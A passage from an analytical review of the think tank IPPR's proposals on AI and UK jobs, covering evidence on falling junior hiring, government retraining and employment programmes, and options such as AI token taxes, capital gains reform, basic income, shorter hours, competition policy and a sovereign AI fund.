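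The evidence on retraining is mixed and, at least in the short run, supports advice more than courses. In a large American trial published in 2017, researchers led by the firm Mathematica randomly assigned jobseekers at 28 local agencies to different levels of help. One-to-one support from staff raised earnings. Adding access to funded training produced no further gain within 30 months, but many people without the funding found courses in other ways, so the comparison is less decisive.

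The gains from training take time to appear. In *What Works?*, Card, Kluve and Weber (2018) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes and found average effects close to zero in the first year, with larger gains from training after two or three years. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005) followed displaced workers in Washington State and estimated that a year of community college raised long-term earnings by about 9 per cent for men and 13 per cent for women. Technical, mathematical and scientific courses accounted for most of the gain, and other courses did little. These results support the report's view that retraining is slow, but they come from periods when displaced workers could move into growing office occupations, some of which AI may close off.

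Workers also need an income while they train. Vickers reports in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?* that UK unemployment benefit is the third lowest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Jung told him that if you quit a job to retrain, you "lose all your income", which discourages people from moving before their employer makes them redundant. This seems a more serious obstacle than a shortage of courses, because even a free course is of little use to a parent who cannot afford six months without pay.

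Britain has already attempted a national programme for workers threatened by automation. The Conservative government announced a National Retraining Scheme in 2017 and tested an online advice service in a few areas, but folded the unfinished scheme into a broader skills fund in 2020. In November 2024 the Labour government announced that it would merge Jobcentre Plus with the National Careers Service in England. The merged service would be close to the National Employment Service that IPPR wanted, provided its staff have time for people who are still in work.

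### Who has been affected so far

Offers of retraining are most useful to people who have lost a job, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI's early effects, where researchers can detect any, fall more on young people who do not get hired.

The most detailed British evidence comes from a King's College London study of millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. According to Vickers, it found that firms whose workforces were highly exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5 per cent on average after the release of ChatGPT. Junior positions fell by 5.8 per cent and accounted for almost all of the job losses. The same firms became 16.3 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies. Vacancies for software engineers and data analysts fell most sharply, while those for some customer-facing jobs rose slightly.

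In *Generative AI*, Egan (2026) of the Bank of England divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure. New online vacancies in the most exposed group had fallen by almost 40 per cent since mid-2022, more than twice the fall in the least exposed group. He warned that the exposed occupations might just be more sensitive to a weak economy. He also cited Henseke and colleagues, who estimated that UK postings in exposed occupations were 5.5 per cent lower by mid-2025 than earlier trends implied. The gap between this estimate and the 40 per cent fall suggests that much of the fall had causes other than AI. In a business survey he cited, only 4 per cent of firms using AI had cut staff because of it.

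Other British figures also make it hard to blame AI alone. LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit's *Entry-level hiring in the UK* reported that all hiring was 14 per cent lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, and that entry-level hiring had fallen about as much. If AI were affecting beginners more than other workers, entry-level hiring should have fallen faster. The differences between occupations look more like an effect of AI. Entry-level hiring was down 29 per cent for accountants and 27 per cent for software engineers, but it was growing in sales and customer-facing roles. That growth is hard to reconcile with IPPR's ranking, which put customer service among the occupations most exposed to here-and-now AI.

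Employers had other reasons to avoid hiring beginners. In April 2025, National Insurance rose and the minimum wage for 18- to 20-year-olds increased by 16 per cent. IBTimes UK's *Graduate Job Vacancies Plunge to 8,383, Reaching a Ten-Year Low* (2026) attributed the decline in graduate recruitment mainly to cost control rather than AI. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* points to home working as another possible factor. It also reports that the junior share of new hires has fallen by 8 to 11 percentage points since 2019 in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia, which suggests that British tax and wage policy cannot be the whole explanation.

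Whatever the cause, the UK's problem is weak hiring. Clare Lombardelli, a Bank of England rate-setter, said young people make up about 40 per cent of the unemployed, according to Financial News' *Lombardelli says UK jobs market is cooling through weak hiring, not firing* (2026).

Foreign studies have found a similar split between young workers and everyone else. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of Americans and put the employment gap for young workers in highly exposed jobs at 19 per cent, up from 13 per cent in the 2025 version. In Germany, the ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) found that employment had fallen among career starters in exposed occupations but was stable overall. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent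 hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Contract terminations had fallen too, and firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people as other firms.

Other evidence points against an AI effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the main American household survey and found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. This does not necessarily contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a bar is missing from the software payroll but is not unemployed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) is a more direct challenge, since a decline that began before ChatGPT must have had some other cause at first.

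The evidence that exposed firms are hiring fewer juniors is fairly good, but the evidence that AI is the main reason is weaker. Even so, the drop in hiring exposes a gap in the second pillar. The similarity metric starts from a worker's old job, and retraining is for people who need to change occupation. A 22-year-old who has never had an office job has no occupation to leave and no employer to offer a course. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan noticed that companies were responding to AI by hiring less, but they proposed nothing specifically for first-time jobseekers. Incentives to create low-exposure jobs would help some of them, but a subsidy for hiring and training beginners would be more direct.

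### What the government has done

By late 2026 the government was doing more for young people than the report had proposed, but less to create jobs that AI cannot easily do. UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), a minister's answer of 30 November, lists free AI training for every adult through AI Skills Boost, with a target of 10 million workers by 2030. It also lists new apprenticeships, AI placements under the Jobs Guarantee, and AI training for more than 400,000 young people through the TechFirst programme.

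AI Skills Boost teaches people to use AI, which may help them keep a job or get more done in it. It does not provide the retraining IPPR wanted, which would help an administrator become a mental health nurse, for example. The programme could still be useful if, as Grant (2026) argues in *Building an AI-ready workforce*, UK workers do not yet have the skills to adopt AI on a large scale. Skills England, the government's skills agency, does cover career changes, and its priority sectors include adult social care and construction. But Vickers found that only 57 per cent of recent apprenticeship starts were in priority occupations.

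The Jobs Guarantee is better aimed at people who never get hired, but it reaches them late. Chancellor Rachel Reeves announced it for young people who had spent 18 months on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, without working or studying. A graduate who started claiming in July 2026 would wait until January 2028, and one who lived with her parents and claimed nothing would never qualify. Jung welcomed the plan but asked who would provide the jobs and whether they would be in "future-proofed industries".

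Experience with subsidised jobs is encouraging. The Future Jobs Fund, which the previous Labour government set up in 2009, paid for six-month jobs for unemployed young people. The Department for Work and Pensions later estimated that, two years after starting, participants were 11 percentage points more likely to be in unsubsidised work than they would otherwise have been. Most retraining schemes achieve less, but the fund operated before employers could give beginners' tasks to AI.

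The government has also taken up the report's idea of helping smaller firms. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan noted that 68 per cent of large firms had adopted AI by 2020, nearly twice the share of medium-sized firms, and feared that small firms would fall behind. The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* promised £5m for each AI Growth Zone, an area chosen for AI investment, to help local businesses adopt AI and train workers. The description doesn't require firms to keep their staff, so the money could as easily fund AI that replaces workers as AI that helps them do their jobs.

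In June 2026, the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up the AI Economics Institute to track how AI is changing jobs. It resembles the public institution that the report suggested for this purpose, but not the coordinating body that IPPR also wanted. The institute has taken over the government's Future of Work Unit, and more than 20 large companies have agreed to share data with it on how they use AI. Its chair is Simon Johnson, whose work with Daron Acemoglu the report cited on tax. Ministers gave the institute another £23m in the 2026 Budget.

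IPPR's proposed coordinating body would have made sure that tax, skills and welfare policies supported each other. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) rules out this role for the institute, describing it as "not a policy-setting body" and leaving decisions with departments. The AI Taskforce, which the government launched in July 2026 under the Minister for AI, is closer to what IPPR proposed because it is responsible for overall AI strategy. But its stated aim is to unlock growth, which it could achieve even if employment in exposed occupations fell.

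The institute could still fill the largest gap in "Transformed by AI" by estimating how many jobs a particular subsidy or tax change would save, since its remit includes models and scenarios as well as data. Its estimates will depend heavily on what data companies share. In *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) want the EU to create a counterpart to the institute, and AI companies to be legally required to give researchers data on how people use their products. In the UK, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to share insights in a joint statement with the government, but the statement gives the government no power to demand data.

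## Sharing the gains, and IPPR's wider economic programme

Where subsidies and retraining fall short, the third pillar would tax the gains from automation, enlarge the safety net and shorten working hours. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan gave it one paragraph in their final chapter and three rows of a table. They suggested "AI taxes" or wealth taxes without saying what would be taxed, at what rates or how much this would raise. They also listed universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, but gave no amount.

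More detailed plans already existed. The report cites a 2021 essay by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who proposed taxing large companies at 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, payable in shares, and distributing the proceeds to American adults. IPPR's own *Fairer tax for a better economy* had earlier proposed an annual tax of between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent on net wealth above £150,000. But when IPPR publicised the 2024 report, its list of recommendations covered green jobs, tax incentives and regulation, and left out AI taxes, basic income and shorter hours.

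### Taxing AI or taxing profits

The best reason for a new tax is that AI could shrink the revenue from existing ones. The government collects £8,630 a year in income tax and employer and employee National Insurance from a job that pays £30,000. The table below shows what happens if AI replaces that employee and the employer keeps the saving as profit.

| | AI costs £5,000 a year | AI costs £30,000 a year |
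|---|---|---|
| Tax lost on the job | £8,630 | £8,630 |
| Rise in the employer's profit | £28,750 | £3,750 |
| Extra corporation tax at 25 per cent | £7,188 | £938 |
| Net loss to the government | £1,442 | £7,692 |

When AI is cheap, corporation tax recovers most of the lost tax revenue, and a rate of 30 per cent would recover nearly all of it. But if AI costs almost as much as the employee did, the money goes to the supplier, and the UK gets very little of it if the supplier's profits arise abroad. In either case, the government may also have to pay benefits to the former employee.

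In *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View* (2026), Roa Powell, a senior research fellow at IPPR, argued that Britain is especially exposed to this problem. She noted that the industries most vulnerable to AI, such as finance and professional services, bring in the largest tax revenues. The companies likely to profit most, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, are largely outside the UK tax base. She wanted ministers to prepare for two outcomes. If a few AI developers take most of the profits, the government should tax them specifically. If the gains spread to every company that uses AI, it should raise corporation tax.

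In August 2026 IPPR published *Taxing times*, a paper by the Oxford political economist Ben Ansell, which suggested an "AI token tax" as a possible way to tax the developers. Tokens are the short pieces of text, each about three quarters of an English word, that a language model reads and produces. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes such a tax as a surcharge on the use of a model, applied at the point of sale. The UK could therefore charge it on sales to British customers even if the developer had no British profits. Ansell thought the tax would require consistent audits of AI companies, and so would probably depend on international cooperation.

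The UK did something similar in 2020, when it introduced a 2 per cent tax on the British revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. Most of the companies affected are American, and successive American administrations have threatened tariffs in response.

Era Dabla-Norris and Ruud de Mooij of the International Monetary Fund raised the more basic objection in 2024 that a tax on AI itself would slow productivity growth. Suppose an accountancy firm pays £100 a month for an AI tool that saves £110 of staff time. A 20 per cent tax raises the price to £120, so the firm stops using the tool, loses the saving and pays no tax. The same tax adds only £1,000 to the price of the £5,000 system in the table. A modest AI tax would therefore change only close decisions, as the National Insurance gap does. It would discourage some uses that help workers and hardly affect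 those that eliminate whole jobs. The rate would have to be 173 per cent to recover the £8,630 from the £5,000 system.

The objection is weaker against a tax on consumers. Brookings' *Future tax policy* distinguishes between taxing AI services when people consume them and taxing the capital used to provide them. It treats a token tax on final users as a consumption tax, which need not deter business investment. But businesses buy most of the AI that could replace employees, so a tax that exempted businesses would avoid the harm to productivity but miss most of the gains IPPR wants to share.

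Dabla-Norris and de Mooij preferred stronger taxes on income from capital, such as profits, dividends and gains on shares. Powell and Jung cited them in recommending that governments consider such taxes in the longer term. These taxes would not require a definition of AI, and they would cover gains from any technology that shifts income from workers to owners.

Ansell proposed taxing capital gains at the same rates as income, with an allowance that IPPR's *Nearly four-fifths of Britain’s rising fiscal costs will come from ageing* (2026) describes as protecting normal returns. For example, if someone buys £100,000 of shares in an AI company and sells them a year later for £130,000, the tax at the current 24 per cent rate for higher earners is £7,200 before any exemptions. With income tax at 45 per cent and an allowance of 5 per cent a year, it would be £11,250. An investor who made only the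 normal 5 per cent would pay nothing, compared with £1,200 now, so the change would discourage ordinary saving less than a simple rise in the rate.

This seems a better starting point than a token tax, although, as Powell pointed out, foreign shareholders in foreign AI companies do not generally pay British capital gains tax. Ansell also suggested an "AI unearned rents tax" for the extreme case in which a few owners hold most AI wealth. It would sustain other people's consumption, but it too would need some way to reach owners abroad.

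### Basic income and the safety net

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan did not treat basic income as an immediate priority. They associated calls to prioritise it with people who assume that AI will soon automate work in general. They thought work still had value in itself, and that well-paid jobs would take pressure off the benefits system. They were equally doubtful about relying on retraining and shorter hours, which they considered useful but too narrow. Powell and Jung later added that people seem to prefer policies that maintain employment to those that replace lost income, and that workers have more economic leverage when employment is high.

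The cost supports their caution. The basic Universal Credit allowance for a single person aged 25 or over is about £5,100 a year. Paying that amount to all of the UK's roughly 55 million adults would cost about £280bn, before any savings on existing benefits. That is nearly twice the entire £144bn gain in output in the report's central scenario for integrated AI. Paying it only to the 4.4 million people who lose their jobs in that scenario would cost about £22bn.

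A targeted safety net is far cheaper than a basic income, but Universal Credit would miss many of the people the report identifies as at risk. It takes a partner's earnings into account and excludes most people with more than £16,000 in savings, so a redundant bookkeeper with a working husband might receive nothing. A temporary payment linked to her previous wage would help her more than a small basic income. The report calls for a larger safety net but does not specify which of these approaches to use.

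IPPR has since offered several options without settling on one. The portable benefits it proposed in May 2026 would include income support. Ansell suggested combining a progressive tax on consumption with either a basic income or a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a threshold. With a threshold of £12,000 and a rate of 50 per cent, for example, someone with no income would receive £6,000 and someone earning £6,000 would receive £3,000. People living on AI wealth would pay the consumption tax when they spent that wealth in Britain, but not while they reinvested it.

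### Shorter working hours

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan saw shorter hours as a way to share out work when demand does not grow, but set no target for the length of the working week. In the earlier example, AI reduced the work of a hundred bookkeepers to what 86 could do. The employer could cut everyone's week from 37 hours to about 32 instead of dismissing 14 people. But if it keeps weekly wages the same, it spends as much on wages as before for the same output and must also pay for the AI, so it has no reason to buy the AI. If pay falls in line with hours, every bookkeeper loses 14 per cent of their income. A government subsidy could make up the difference, but unlike support during a recession, it would have no obvious end date.

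Experience in France and Germany is discouraging. Crépon and Kramarz (2002), in *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39*, studied France's one-hour cut to the standard working week in 1982, which largely protected monthly pay. They estimated that 2 to 4 per cent of affected workers lost their jobs as a result. Hunt (1999), in *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?*, found that when German unions negotiated shorter hours, hourly wages rose enough to offset the reduction and employment did not increase. AI might make shorter hours more affordable by raising output per hour, but only if employers share that gain with their staff.

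Work-sharing also depends on the amount of work being fixed. If lower prices bring in more customers, a firm may need all its staff at full hours, and a legal limit on hours would hold back output. Even where demand is flat, spare hours in one occupation do not help someone with different skills. A hospital that cuts nurses' hours cannot fill the gap with redundant graphic designers. And if AI can do a whole job more cheaply than a person, there are no hours left to share. Work-sharing therefore suits occupations where AI saves everyone some time and customers do not want more of the product. Some people would welcome a shorter week for its own sake, whether or not it saved jobs.

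### Competition policy

Competition policy helps smaller firms adopt AI, and it also affects who keeps the gains. An AI supplier with few rivals can charge nearly as much as it costs to employ the worker its software replaces. Competition would leave more of the saving with British firms and their customers.

In IPPR's August 2026 paper *Bottleneck Britain*, Powell argued that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) already has suitable powers. Under a 2024 law it can designate dominant digital firms and impose rules on their conduct. Powell thought the problem was a lack of support from senior politicians, and wanted ministers to tell the CMA to prioritise lowering barriers for new competitors over investment from dominant companies. Powell and Jung had earlier complained that the CMA's new chair was a former Amazon executive and that the government had asked the regulator to emphasise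 investment.

A survey of 417 businesses accompanied the paper. According to IPPR's *Big tech market power holds us back* (2026), 68 per cent thought it would be costly, disruptive or impossible to leave their main technology provider, and more than a third had decided against offering a product because of a dominant technology company. On average, 72 per cent believed each of three competition measures would let them lower prices or improve their products. IPPR designed the survey and included only businesses that rely heavily on digital platforms or infrastructure. These firms have good reason to want cheaper suppliers, and telling a survey they would lower prices doesn't commit them to doing so. The finding about switching is more useful because it describes their present situation.

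IPPR calculated that cutting app store commissions to about 12 per cent would have moved £1.4bn from technology giants to UK developers in 2024, according to City AM's *CMA must tackle Apple and Google duopoly to ‘unlock UK growth’*. The money would go first to software businesses, which might not share it with their employees.

IPPR does not address the tension between stronger competition and its first pillar. Competition would make AI cheaper, which would make replacing staff more profitable. An independent accountancy practice might survive because it could afford the same software as a large rival, but still employ fewer bookkeepers. Competition can spread gains between firms, but it does not replace taxes or benefits for people who lose their jobs.

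### From citizens' wealth funds to AI directionism

Many of these ideas are older than generative AI. IPPR's Centre for Economic Justice continues the work of a two-year commission on reforming the economy that reported in 2018. That year, IPPR's Carys Roberts and Mathew Lawrence proposed a citizens' wealth fund, a publicly owned pool of investments whose returns would go to the population. They expected it to reach £186bn by 2029–30 and then pay £10,000 to every UK-born citizen at age 25. They saw it as a response to unequal ownership of wealth, whatever caused the inequality.

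The report's other main source was IPPR's work on industrial strategy, in which IPPR argued that government should influence the kind of economic growth as well as the amount. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan applied this idea in an October 2023 paper on AI for public value. They argued that companies would not produce all of AI's social benefits unless policy gave them a reason to, and called for subsidies, taxes, regulation and public digital infrastructure. *Transformed by AI* took the same approach, with employment as the main goal.

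IPPR's 2025 papers looked beyond jobs. In *New politics of AI*, Jung (2025) called for bold policy targets to match the speed of the technology. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan then examined 3,200 organisations whose products or services involve AI. Powell and Jung report that 85 per cent of the applications in that study were for general process improvements and only 15 per cent for specific problems in particular sectors. In health, for instance, far more firms worked on clinical uses than on prevention.

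In April 2026 *Acceleration is not a strategy* named the approach "AI directionism". Powell and Jung contrasted it with policies that speed up AI adoption and with those that only limit its risks. They wanted European governments to choose public goals for AI and pursue them through procurement, regulation and investment, alongside stronger competition and a fairer distribution of the gains. The paper repeats the 2024 call to reward firms for raising workers' productivity instead of automating their roles, and still recommends support for green and care jobs. It does not recommend ringfencing, shorter hours or basic income. It concludes that government efforts to share AI's benefits, for example by giving the public a stake in them, have been "lacking entirely".

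The main addition is a sovereign AI fund, which would buy stakes in AI companies and return some of the profits to the public. The government could own shares in both developers and users of AI, so it would not need to predict which will make the most money. It could also buy shares in foreign companies, which would partly solve the problem of the tax base. The UK already has a Sovereign AI Fund to support domestic companies, and IPPR (2026) called for any windfalls from it to go back to the public.

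The fund would have to be much larger to make a real difference to people who lose their jobs. Powell puts the government's investment in sovereign AI capability at £500m. Even if the government spent all of that on shares and their value rose tenfold, selling them would only fund a single payment of about £1,100 to each of the 4.4 million workers in the central scenario. If the government kept the shares and paid out 4 per cent of their value a year, each worker would get about £45 a year. A fund on the scale proposed in 2018 could do far more, but the government would first have to raise the money through taxes, borrowing or asset sales. It would also lose money if AI shares fell.

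In April 2026 Powell and Jung listed a paper on a "pandemic preparedness" approach to AI disruption of the labour market as forthcoming that year. It does not appear to have come out, as IPPR's list of Jung's recent publications did not include it on 3 December 2026. Its absence matters because, according to Powell, governments are unlikely to spend heavily before AI causes serious job losses, but may be too late if they wait. One answer would be to agree in advance on support that starts automatically when, say, unemployment in exposed occupations reaches a certain level, but IPPR has not yet published such a plan.

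### How politicians have responded

IPPR was optimistic about the government at first. In its *Government's AI Action Plan is a first step* (2025), Jung said ministers had made clear that they understood the need to steer AI. By June 2026, Powell was criticising ministers' silence on jobs that AI might eliminate.

IPPR's access to government improved that summer, when Andy Burnham became Prime Minister. The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) described the think tank as close to his leadership team. City AM's *State pension set to pile pain on next generation of taxpayers* noted that its former employees included the energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh, and the chief of staff to the Chancellor, John Healey. These connections make it easier for IPPR to present its ideas to ministers, but they are not evidence that ministers agree with its tax proposals.

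Ansell's paper attracted attention mostly for suggesting that the wealthiest working pensioners should pay slightly more tax. In *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?* (Ansell, 2026), he recalled that Mel Stride, then the Conservative shadow chancellor, attacked the suggestion, as did newspaper columnists and angry pensioners. His ideas for replacing revenue lost to AI made no tabloid headlines. If a small tax rise for well-paid pensioners provokes this much opposition, a government would presumably find a broad wealth tax even harder to introduce.

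In August 2026 the Labour MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund to help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth from it (*A Piece of the Machine*, 2026). His proposal is similar to IPPR's sovereign fund. In September Darren Jones, a former Labour Cabinet minister, warned that automation could reduce tax receipts while increasing demand for welfare (IBTimes UK, *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy*, 2026).

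Jones quantified the warning in a lecture on 30 November, published in IPPR's journal as *A modern Britain*, using estimates from the Windfall Trust, a non-profit. The Trust estimates that AI could affect between one and seven million UK workers, reduce taxes from work by up to £50bn and add up to £20bn to welfare spending. If the highest figures all belong to the same scenario, the lost tax is about £7,100 per worker, which is plausible for people on ordinary wages. The extra welfare spending is about £2,900 per worker, little more than half the basic Universal Credit allowance, so the Trust must have assumed that many of those affected would find other work or not qualify for benefits.

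Jones also warned that Britain could become a customer of American technology, while other countries taxed the wealth that technology generated in Britain. IPPR's *Locked in*, published the same month, likewise warned that AI's economic gains could flow overseas. Jones wanted government to make the transition "pro-worker" and Britain to create more AI of its own. His view of the problem is very close to IPPR's, but when discussing AI he did not propose a new tax, a public fund or a change to benefits, the most contentious part of IPPR's recommendations.

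On the day of the lecture, the Labour MP Liz Kendall wrote in *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026) that AI had not so far been a top priority for the government. She wanted it to run through every part of Burnham's ten-year plan and to feature in the next Spending Review. The review sets departments' budgets, so it could fund more retraining or a larger employment service, but new taxes on AI gains would normally have to wait for a Budget.
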